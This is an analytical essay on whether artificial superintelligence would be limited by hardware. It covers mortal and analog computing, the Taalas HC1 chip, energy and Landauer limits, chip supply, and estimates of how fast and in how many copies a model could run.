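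Living neurons can learn by themselves, but nobody can back them up. Kagan and colleagues (2022), working with the Australian company Cortical Labs, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. The electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells then received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Their rallies grew longer within minutes. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a computer that uses this technology, the CL1, for about $35,000. Anything its neurons learn is lost when they die, and the company says the machine can keep them alive for up to six months.

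The culture that played Pong had about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, and it played badly. It was far less capable than Bostrom's superintelligent cortical tissue would be. A larger culture would need a supply of blood or something similar, because cells deep inside thick tissue can't get enough oxygen from the surrounding liquid.

Enhancing human brains has the advantage of starting from general intelligence, but the available methods are weak. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average with the genetic predictors of the time. Better predictors would increase the gain, but the child would still take about 20 years to grow up. Brain implants might work faster. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and has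 allowed paralysed people to control a computer by thought. This restores an ability most people have, but no implant has yet made anyone much more intelligent than an ordinary person.

### Getting the knowledge out

If one of these routes did lead to a superintelligence, its owners would have a strong incentive to copy it. They could try distillation, the training by imitation that Hinton likened to education. This would be slow between mortal computers, but the student could instead be a digital model, which the owners could copy as often as they liked after one slow course of training.

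How well this worked would depend on how much the teacher could say. Someone who talked at 150 words a minute for ten hours a day would produce about 33 million words in a year, or 44 million tokens. Meta reported training its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which that speaker would need more than 300,000 years to produce. An analog machine that produced text much faster than a person would be easier to distill. The student could also learn first from everything humans have written, and might then need only the part of the teacher's knowledge that was new. It's unclear how much of a superintelligence's ability would transfer this way. A pupil can hear a chess grandmaster explain thousands of moves and still not become a grandmaster.

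Reading out the knowledge directly would avoid this bottleneck. Engineers could measure every component of an analog chip, including its quirks, and simulate the whole device on a digital computer. Analog components are noisy, so the chip must already tolerate small errors in its weights, and the measurements would only have to be accurate to about the level of that noise. The simulation might use far more power than the chip, but it would be an ordinary program. Reading out living tissue would amount to brain emulation, with all the difficulties that Sandberg and Bostrom described.

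So an ASI on mortal hardware might be impossible to copy at first and become copyable later. The delay could be months for an analog chip designed to be measured, and perhaps many decades for a brain.

### A model fixed into silicon

Taalas's HC1 chip, which has a language model wired into its circuits, is a borderline case. Taalas presented it in February 2026, and it runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024.

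The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains how this works, as far as the company would reveal it. The weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, told the outlet that one transistor can both store a four-bit weight and do the multiplication that goes with it. The weights therefore never have to travel from memory to a processor. A smaller, rewritable memory on the same chip holds the key-value cache and any fine-tuning, in the form of small sets of extra weights. These let the owner adjust the model's behaviour slightly, but not replace the model.

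Taalas gives the speed as more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user, or nearly 13,000 English words. At that rate the chip could write a long novel in about ten seconds. An ordinary chip would have difficulty reaching this speed for a single user, even with such a small model, because it would have to move the weights from memory to the processors for each token. At four bits each, 8 billion weights take up 4 gigabytes, so moving them 17,000 times a second would take 68,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, more than four times what the memory on a Rubin chip could deliver by Ma and Patterson's figures.

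The company ran its own benchmarks, and no independent measurements were available when the chip came out. But heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports getting almost 16,000 tokens per second in the public demonstration, so the claim is probably about right. For the same model, the article lists about 230 tokens per second on Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Nvidia, and 1,936 on hardware from Cerebras, the fastest rival it lists.

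The speed came with lower quality. Llama 3.1 8B was already old and weak by the standards of early 2026, and Bajic acknowledged that storing most of its weights in three bits each had made it somewhat worse. Larger models would have to be split across many chips. Taalas expected its next generation to hold 20 billion weights per chip, and a company executive told The Next Platform that a model with trillions of weights would need only a few tens of chips. At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would need 50 chips, but Kimi K3 would need 140.

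AMD evidently saw promise in the approach. It announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026), and it completed the purchase on 17 November (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The price was about $2.9 billion (also reported in Tech.eu, 2026, *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B*) in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD plans to use the technology in systems that also contain its general-purpose AI chips.

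In an HC1, software and hardware are almost the same thing. The model is a pattern of metal and transistors, much as Bennett says all software is. Yet it is easy to copy exactly, because the chip is digital and the factory can make as many as the customer orders. If one chip burns out, another contains the same weights. This would count as immortal computation by Hinton's definition, even though nobody can move the model from the chip to another machine like a file.

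Copying is slower when the model is built into the chip. Putting a new model on the chip takes two months and requires altering two of its metal layers. After that, each copy is another chip that someone has to manufacture, ship and plug in. An ASI that existed only in this form could not spread quickly across the internet. It also couldn't rewrite its own weights, apart from the small adjustments that the rewritable memory allows. But anyone who still had the original file could run the same model on ordinary hardware, though more slowly.

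## The view that it would be software limited by its machines

On the third view, ASI would be software, but all its thinking would require chips, memory and electricity, which would be scarce. Its owners could copy the software in minutes but might wait years for the hardware to run another copy.

People who argue this way tend to merge three claims. The strongest is that nobody could build a machine powerful enough for ASI. A weaker claim is that ASI can arrive and spread only as fast as companies build chip factories and power stations. The third is that hardware only determines the price of superintelligent thought, so anyone able to pay could have as much as they wanted. A shortage of chips is evidence about the pace and price of ASI, but it doesn't show that a powerful enough machine can't be built.

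### Why moving data is the expensive part

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes the physical argument in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He later disclosed that an AI model had produced more than 95 percent of the text from his dictated thoughts. He complains that people who forecast superintelligence treat it as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical". A machine has to bring data together in one place before it can compute. As transistors shrink, computing takes fewer resources, but the data still has to travel. This is why a chip's larger caches (memory built into the chip) are slower than its small ones, even though they use the same technology. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily fit far more arithmetic onto a chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to keep up.

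*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical energy figures for CMOS, today's standard chip technology. One operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while reading a single bit from a chip's main memory uses about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as doing one operation with it.

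For each token, a model like Kimi K3 reads about 52 gigabytes of weights, which would take about 2 joules at these rates. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, would take about 0.03 joules. Batching spreads the energy used for each reading over many conversations.

Moving data also takes time, because no signal can travel faster than light. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip. A signal between two chips 300 metres apart in a large data centre takes at least a microsecond, or about 1,800 cycles, so the two chips can be used together only for tasks that can be done despite this delay.

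The speed of light limits how large a machine can be if all its parts have to work together at full speed. It is much less of an obstacle to matching the brain, because neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second.

Packing the parts closer together shortens the delays but makes the heat harder to remove. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine would use about 10 watts at a clock rate of a thousand cycles per second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. At the highest rate, a machine the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Dettmers, commenting online as tim_dettmers, has similarly argued that silicon as dense as a brain would overheat. But the designers of a data centre can spread the chips out and accept longer delays, so heat limits how compact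 a fast machine can be more than it limits what the machine can do.

### Are chips still getting better?

Dettmers thinks hardware has nearly stopped improving. By his account, graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each bring a one-time improvement, such as faster memory and circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers. They have also moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, which need less memory and simpler arithmetic. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

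Dettmers combines this with the general claim that "linear progress needs exponential resources". If each step of the same size takes ten times the resources of the last, the resources needed per step grow a thousandfold over three steps. He says that improvements in GPUs used to absorb this growth, and that once those improvements stop, developers will have to pay for it. In December 2025 he predicted one or perhaps two more years of scaling (progress from using more computing power) and called superintelligence "a fantasy".

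The evidence on chips doesn't entirely support Dettmers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the historical rate of improvement in AI chips as about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. If that rate held from 2018 to 2025, chips became about six times more cost-effective in the period when he says they had maxed out. He could reply that much of this came from the features he lists. The gain from going from 16 bits to 4 bits can't be repeated, and Taalas found that storing weights in three bits made its model somewhat worse.

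Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, answered this kind of pessimism a week after Dettmers's essay appeared. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10 percent. Fu also pointed out that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, and that developers had barely begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips. He and Dettmers later discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast, in the episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

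Fu's figures show that chips have unused capacity, but not how much of it anyone can recover. Chips that spend most of their time waiting for weights would show low utilisation even with excellent software, and Dettmers complains about this waiting. Using the whole capacity would speed up training by a factor of five at most. But there was no plateau in the first of Dettmers's two years, and leading models were still improving quickly in late 2026.

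Even if Dettmers is right about GPUs, rising costs only make each step slower. We can't tell from them how many steps separate today's models from ASI, or whether further steps become unaffordable anywhere near human intelligence. Dettmers thinks humans have reached a physical boundary because a pregnant woman could not eat and digest enough to feed a larger-brained child as well as herself, but data centres don't have that limit. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, as much as 95 million brains use at 20 watts each.

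The disagreement is also partly about how to define AGI. Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can do economically useful physical work, which he expects to remain expensive. A machine that far outperformed humans at cognitive tasks could therefore fall outside his definition because it lacked a robot capable of that work.

### The least energy a computation can use

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computing. According to Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which leaves out the ln 2.)

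Computers constantly erase bits during ordinary computation. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which. Losing that information necessarily releases heat.

Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum. Ho and colleagues put the H100 at 80 billion transistors, 1.83 billion cycles per second and 700 watts, and assume that about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle. That gives about 5 × 10^-17 joules per switch, including the energy lost in the wires, or about 17,000 times the Landauer limit.

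Engineers probably can't close most of that gap with conventional designs. A transistor that used only the minimum energy would make errors constantly. Ho and colleagues expect reliable operation to take 10 to 100 times more energy, and the wires need energy too. Allowing for this, they estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation. They cite an earlier finding that GPU energy efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years from the H100, and newer chips have already achieved part of that improvement.

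This estimate excludes designs that break with today's technology, including chips that compute where the data is stored. The most radical alternative is reversible computing, in which every operation preserves enough information to reconstruct its inputs. If no information is erased, Landauer's principle sets no minimum on energy use. Michael Frank, one of the few specialists in the field, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. Nobody has shown that it can work well at scale, so it would be rash to rely on it or rule it out.

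A dispute over Cannell's essay shows how easily physical and engineering limits get confused. Cannell wrote that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limits, in part because its wiring must lose energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could in principle recover the launch energy when stopping it. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Wires that lose no energy are physically possible, but the known options are superconductors, which need extreme cooling, and light, whose wavelength makes it awkward to use inside a chip.

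Physical limits allow the energy used per switch to fall by a factor of about 17,000, and perhaps by much more with reversible computing, but familiar engineering methods allow a factor of only a few hundred.

### The brain's 20 watts

The brain is the usual evidence that intelligence need not take much energy. It runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of what one H100 uses. These figures aren't enough to compare the efficiency of the two, because nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, or even what should count as one.

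A common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count synapses. The brain has about 2 × 10^14 of them, and Cannell assumes that each is active about once every two seconds and does the work of one or a few multiplications. That gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest likely figure for emulating a brain is 10^18, at least a thousand times higher.

Landauer's principle implies that the brain, running on 20 watts at body temperature, can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The true figure is probably far lower. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit,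 according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020).

The table shows how many H100s would match each figure, assuming each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. The last row counts every erased bit as a whole operation, which is a large overcount.

| Assumed operations per second in a brain | H100s needed to match it | Power used by those chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 70 watts |
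| 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 700 kilowatts |
| 7 × 10^21 | 7 million | 4.9 gigawatts |

Depending on the row, the brain is between about 4 times and 250 million times more energy-efficient than the chip. Yet even in the last row, manufacturers have already made enough chips to match one brain's arithmetic.

The table leaves out memory, where Cannell thinks the brain has its real advantage. A synapse stores its weight and does the multiplication in the same place, so the weight never has to be moved. Cannell calculates that a GPU reading all the weights of a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second would use about 300 kilowatts, as much power as 15,000 brains. Many copies could share each reading of the weights, but running a single copy would be very wasteful.

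Existing models look less wasteful when compared with the brain by energy used per token. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens, and the brain uses about 6 joules for each, while Kimi K3 uses 2 joules per token to read its weights. A fair comparison would also count the energy used by the rest of the hardware and the cooling, and would allow for everything a brain does besides choosing words. Still, these figures give little evidence of a hardware limit.

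### An attempt to prove a ceiling

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, claim to find a limit in the energy the machines would need. They start from a simulation by Switzerland's Blue Brain Project, which models brain tissue in great biological detail. The simulation drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity in 10 million neurons. For the 100 billion neurons they attribute to a human brain, the same method would need 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than the brain.

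They correct for the slowness by multiplying the power by 30,000. They then multiply by three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and they assume that an ASI would surpass people by at least that margin. The result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. If the ASI had to outdo all eight billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

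Both results are about four times too high because of an arithmetic error, since 2.7 gigawatts is 225 million times the 12 watts the paper allows for a brain, not 900 million times. The error hardly matters at this scale. The bigger problem is the paper's assumption that an ASI would have to do as much computing as a detailed biological simulation. By the same reasoning, someone could calculate how much power a supercomputer needs to simulate a pocket calculator atom by atom, and conclude that arithmetic takes too much power for machines to do.

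Landauer's principle also counts against the assumption. To keep up with a living brain, the scaled-up simulation would need about 4 × 10^23 operations per second. That is about 60 times the number of bits a 20-watt brain could erase each second under Landauer's limit, so the brain can hardly be doing that much computing itself. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that Landauer bounds are a helpful answer to people who think matching the brain takes as much computing as a very detailed biophysical simulation.

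Stiefel and Coggan wrote that highly simplified artificial neurons would "certainly not suffice" for a human-like intelligence. Language models consist of such neurons and have since achieved gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that some difficult thinking can be done without imitating a brain's biology, using far less power than their method would predict. Stiefel and Coggan would not accept it as a refutation, because they don't count success in limited domains.

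### How fast the machines can be built

The best argument that machines would be scarce is based on their supply. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the same total peak speed as about 20 million H100s. Perhaps the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was running, because chips take time to install. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

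Individual sites are already very large. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The AI company xAI plans to expand its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to around 1.4 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total, with 1.9 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, Colossus 2 would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces, although newer chips should reduce this.

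Chips, memory and grid connections are all in short supply. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips. Prices of ordinary memory rose steeply from late 2025 as these companies shifted production towards AI, and a new memory factory takes years to build. A typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier. xAI built the first part of its original Colossus site in about four months in 2024, but had to bring in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity.

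These delays haven't stopped the stock of chips from growing. In the 2023 argument over his essay, Cannell pointed out that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time. That increase did not take long. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone, and that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in two years.

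Growth at that rate can't last long. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, 16 million H100-equivalents use about 18 gigawatts, or 1.5 percent of American generating capacity. If the stock of chips tripled every year for four more years, and their energy efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the stock would use about 520 gigawatts, more than 40 percent of that capacity. Money also limits growth. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. The leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Once they can't increase their share, quadrupling their computing power each year would require world spending to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

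A slowdown of this kind would not cap what AI can do. As Epoch AI points out, the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, newer chips would still be better, and companies could train new models on the chips they had. Better software might also get more out of each chip. A developer that needed ten times as much computing power for ASI might have to wait several more years but would not have to give up.

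An ASI might not have to wait for new factories to get more chips. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest did other work, such as choosing which posts people see on social media. An ASI valuable enough to outbid those users could take over their chips. Anthropic has done something similar by agreeing to rent all of xAI's original Colossus data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

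### What the price might be

Electricity is a small part of the price of computing today. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. The chips are the main expense, and their owners can charge more when demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI reports that renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30 percent more in 2026.

Estimates of AI's energy costs need checking, because some are impossible. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* claims that exponential growth in energy use is limiting AI, and that running ChatGPT 3.5 cost about $700,000 a day in energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that one chatbot would have drawn a constant 290 megawatts, but all of OpenAI's data centres had only about 200 megawatts at the end of 2023.

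The cost of running an ASI would depend mostly on how many chips each copy needed, which nobody knows. If a copy needed 30 chips, like the model in the earlier training example, a medium-sized company could afford several. If it needed a million, one copy would cost about $18 billion a year at the same $50 per chip per day. The $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026 would cover at most two copies.

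## How fast it would think and how many copies could run

A company that could afford only two copies of an ASI might still get a lot of work from them if each thought thousands of times faster than a person. Many people expect such speeds because electronic components are so much faster than neurons. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. A mind that much faster than ours would do a century of thinking in about five minutes.

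Bostrom argued that the brain can't quickly work through long chains of steps, in which each step needs the result of the one before, because its neurons are slow. Anything a person does in under a second can't involve many more than a hundred steps in a row, so the brain relies on billions of neurons working at the same time. A computer can work in parallel and also run long chains quickly, and many useful algorithms consist of such chains.

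Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more cautious version of the speed argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They calculate that a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a human even if transistors had to switch a thousand times in a row to do the work of one neural spike. They present this as a point about what physics allows, and they leave out the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. They would be surprised if that computation took well over a thousand steps in a row, but they acknowledge that scientists haven't agreed on how many transistors it would take.

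We can check the larger ratio against language models, whose speed is easy to measure in tokens per second. For human thinking speed, Epoch AI uses a figure of about 380 words a minute, which is roughly 8 tokens a second. A machine ten million times faster would have to produce more than 80 million tokens a second, or one for every 24 cycles of a 2 gigahertz chip. But for each token, Meta's Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from 2024, has to do 320 large multiplications one after another, four in each of its 80 layers, and no chip could finish those in 24 cycles.

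A neuron could fire at most about 25 times in the time a person takes to think one token, so a brain could take far fewer steps in a row per token than today's models do. These extra steps use up part of the chip's speed advantage.

The ten-million ratio is more realistic for work that a model can hand to an ordinary program. To multiply a million pairs of numbers, the model can write a few lines of code and have the answers almost at once.

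### Why a model is slower than its chips

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives formulas for how much the need to read weights from memory slows a model down. Suppose a chip runs *b* conversations at once on a model with *N* weights, each taking up *p* bytes. The chip can read *B* bytes a second from memory and do *C* operations a second. The time per token is whichever of these is longer:

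- reading the weights, which takes (*p* × *N*) / *B*
- doing the arithmetic, which takes (2 × *N* × *b*) / *C*

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 GPU can read about 3.6 terabytes a second, so it needs about 4.4 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. This limits any conversation to about 225 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 16 microseconds, so with a single user the processors would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time.

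The operator can fill that idle time with other conversations. Up to about 280 of them can share each reading of the weights without slowing one another down, for a total of more than 60,000 tokens a second. After that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and every conversation slows down. Erdil concludes that an operator with enough customers should run at exactly this point. Running fewer conversations makes each token more expensive but no faster, and running more makes them slower but no cheaper. (This simple version ignores the stored context of each conversation, which the chip also has to read for every token.)

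To go faster, the operator can split the model over several chips so that each has less to read. But the chips have to combine their results after every multiplication, and a message from one to the next takes about a microsecond at best. In Erdil's model, the number of these hops grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. For *G* chips and a model with *L* layers, the time per token is:

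*L* × 4 × 2(√*G* − 1) × 1 microsecond + (*p* × *N*) / (*G* × *B*)

The first term is the time spent on messages and the second is the time spent reading. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, the formula gives these results:

| H100s | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Messages (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 97 |
| 9 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 179 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 243 |
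| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 163 |

The model runs fastest on about 25 chips, and adding more slows it down. Erdil reports that the fastest service running this model on Nvidia chips in 2024 produced about 150 tokens a second, which is reasonably close to the formula's maximum, given how simple the calculation is. He also finds that running at top speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest setting.

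With eight times the memory bandwidth, the top speed in this example would rise only about 2.4 times, because the chips would still have to wait for each other. Designers can reduce this waiting by having large groups of chips pass messages along a branching tree instead of around a ring. They can also use a layout like that of Google's PaLM models, which could halve the number of times the chips need to combine their results. In this example, that halving would make the model about 50% faster.

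### How fast models run today

The website Artificial Analysis regularly measures the speed of commercial models. The table shows speeds from its *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026, along with each model's score on the site's index of intelligence. The last column is each model's speed divided by Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought.

| Model | Intelligence score | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed |
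|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 60 | 89 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | 59 | 94 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | 57 | 67 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 30 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max effort) | 36 | 235 | 28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 428 | 51 |
| Mercury 2.5 | none given | 1,178 | 140 |
| Celeris-1 | none given | 1,581 | 190 |

The leading models were about ten times faster than a person, which is a millionth of the ratio of chip speed to neuron speed. Models that ran much faster either scored far lower or had no score.

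The human figure is uncertain, since nobody can count the words in a thought and a lot of thinking isn't in words. If people think at the speed of ordinary speech, 150 words a minute, Claude Opus 5.5 is 28 times faster. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumes that people think at 10 words a second, which would make the model only 7 times faster.

The number of tokens a model produces per second is also a poor guide to how soon it finishes a task. At its maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten minutes to start its answer. If it was producing hidden reasoning at its usual speed during that time, it wrote about 59,000 tokens, which would take a person nearly two hours to think. But a person might have needed much less thinking to reach the same answer, in which case the model may not have been faster.

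Epoch AI cites evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. On software tasks that take a person about an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A person thinks the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens in an hour by Epoch AI's measure, so the model needed 3 to 33 times as many. At 90 tokens a second, producing them would take about 20 minutes to three hours. An ASI might need fewer tokens, but today's models lose much of their speed advantage by using so many.

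Operators can partly choose how fast a model runs. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 normally ran at 52.8 tokens a second but had a fast mode that was about 2.5 times as fast. Unusual hardware can increase speed far more. The HC1 chip runs its small built-in model about 2,000 times faster than human thought.

To think 10,000 times faster than a person, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest is possible, a model would have to produce about 84,000 tokens a second. That is only five times the speed of the HC1 but 900 times the speed of Claude Opus 5.5. So the claim isn't physically absurd, but nobody has run a large model at anything like that speed.

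### Speed or copies

The same chips can run a few fast copies or many slow ones. Dean worked out this tradeoff for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI research speeds up until a company has ASI at the end of 2027. He imagined 1,000 chips of a kind a leading AI company might design for itself by then. Each would have 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, 200 times its memory bandwidth, and 17.8 terabytes of memory, and would cost about $600,000.

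The model in his example has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at four bits each. He assumed each copy holds about 20,000 tokens of text in memory, which takes another 25 gigabytes.

To run as many copies as possible, the company would put a full set of weights on every chip. With 1.8 terabytes set aside for other purposes, each chip would have 11 terabytes left for stored text, enough for 440 copies, so the 1,000 chips could run 440,000. But for each round of tokens, a chip would have to read all 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of stored text. At 720 terabytes a second, it could do this 45 times a second.

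To run the copies as fast as possible, the company would instead spread each set of weights over ten chips and run only ten copies on each group of chips. Together, the ten chips would have just over 5 terabytes to read and ten times the bandwidth of one chip, so each copy could produce about 1,350 tokens a second. The company would run only 1,000 copies in total.

The first and last rows of the table are Dean's. The middle row follows from the same assumptions, with 100 copies on each group of ten chips.

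| Copies | Data read per round of tokens | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 16 terabytes | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 10,000 | 7.5 terabytes | 960 | 9.6 million |
| 1,000 | 5.3 terabytes | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

From the first row to the last, each copy becomes 30 times faster, but total output falls by about fourteen-fifteenths. The first 21-fold gain in speed only halves the output, because 100 copies still share each reading of the weights. The final 40 percent increase in speed removes six-sevenths of what remains. An owner would choose the last row only for a very urgent problem.

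Both of Dean's extremes are probably too optimistic, because he considered only memory. To run at 45 tokens a second, the 440,000 copies would need about 4 × 10^17 operations a second from each chip. That is the maximum for a chip equal to 100 H100s, even if it handled 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Chips rarely get close to their maximum arithmetic speed, so the copies would probably run slower than that.

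Communication between chips could also limit the fast copies. Dean's model has 250 layers, so with four multiplications per layer, each token needs 1,000 multiplications, one after another. At 1,350 tokens a second, each multiplication could take only three-quarters of a microsecond, less time than today's Nvidia chips need to pass one message. Erdil's formula would limit both faster rows to about 200 tokens a second. Dean assumed that the links between chips would be fast enough, and said he was relatively confident that such bottlenecks would not change his results much. He could be right if engineers designed the chips for this purpose, or if the model had fewer layers. But his top speed requires a big improvement in the links as well as in the memory.

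In Dean's forecast, the company chooses something in between. In early 2027, it runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second to automate its research, and by the last quarter it runs 600,000 at 430. This takes only 6 percent of its computing power. (His summary is more generous, with about a million copies at 500 words a second by the end of the year. Part of the difference may be that the other figures are averages for the quarter.)

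Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. He expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. The model's size is much harder to check. Dean assumed that better software would shrink it from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027, while its abilities grew from those of an ordinary researcher to those of an ASI. If an ASI needed 200 trillion weights, the same chips could run only about a hundredth as many copies at the same speed.

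### Seven million digital workers

Dean was describing chips that did not yet exist. In October 2025, Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the chips it already had. It counted only tasks that AI could already do and described the calculation as speculative. The calculation goes like this:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and used about 44 percent of them to run models, which comes to 480,000.
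2. If those chips achieved between 5 and 30 percent of their full speed, they could do about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so they could produce somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
3. As a check, ChatGPT users sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter as much again from software developers who used the model directly, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.
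4. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives 80 million workers.
5. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a human one. Going by METR's tasks, the model needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's work, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the last two steps, Epoch AI arrived at about 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, so we can conclude little more from the estimate than that the number is large. Epoch AI also stressed that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because no model could do every part of their jobs.

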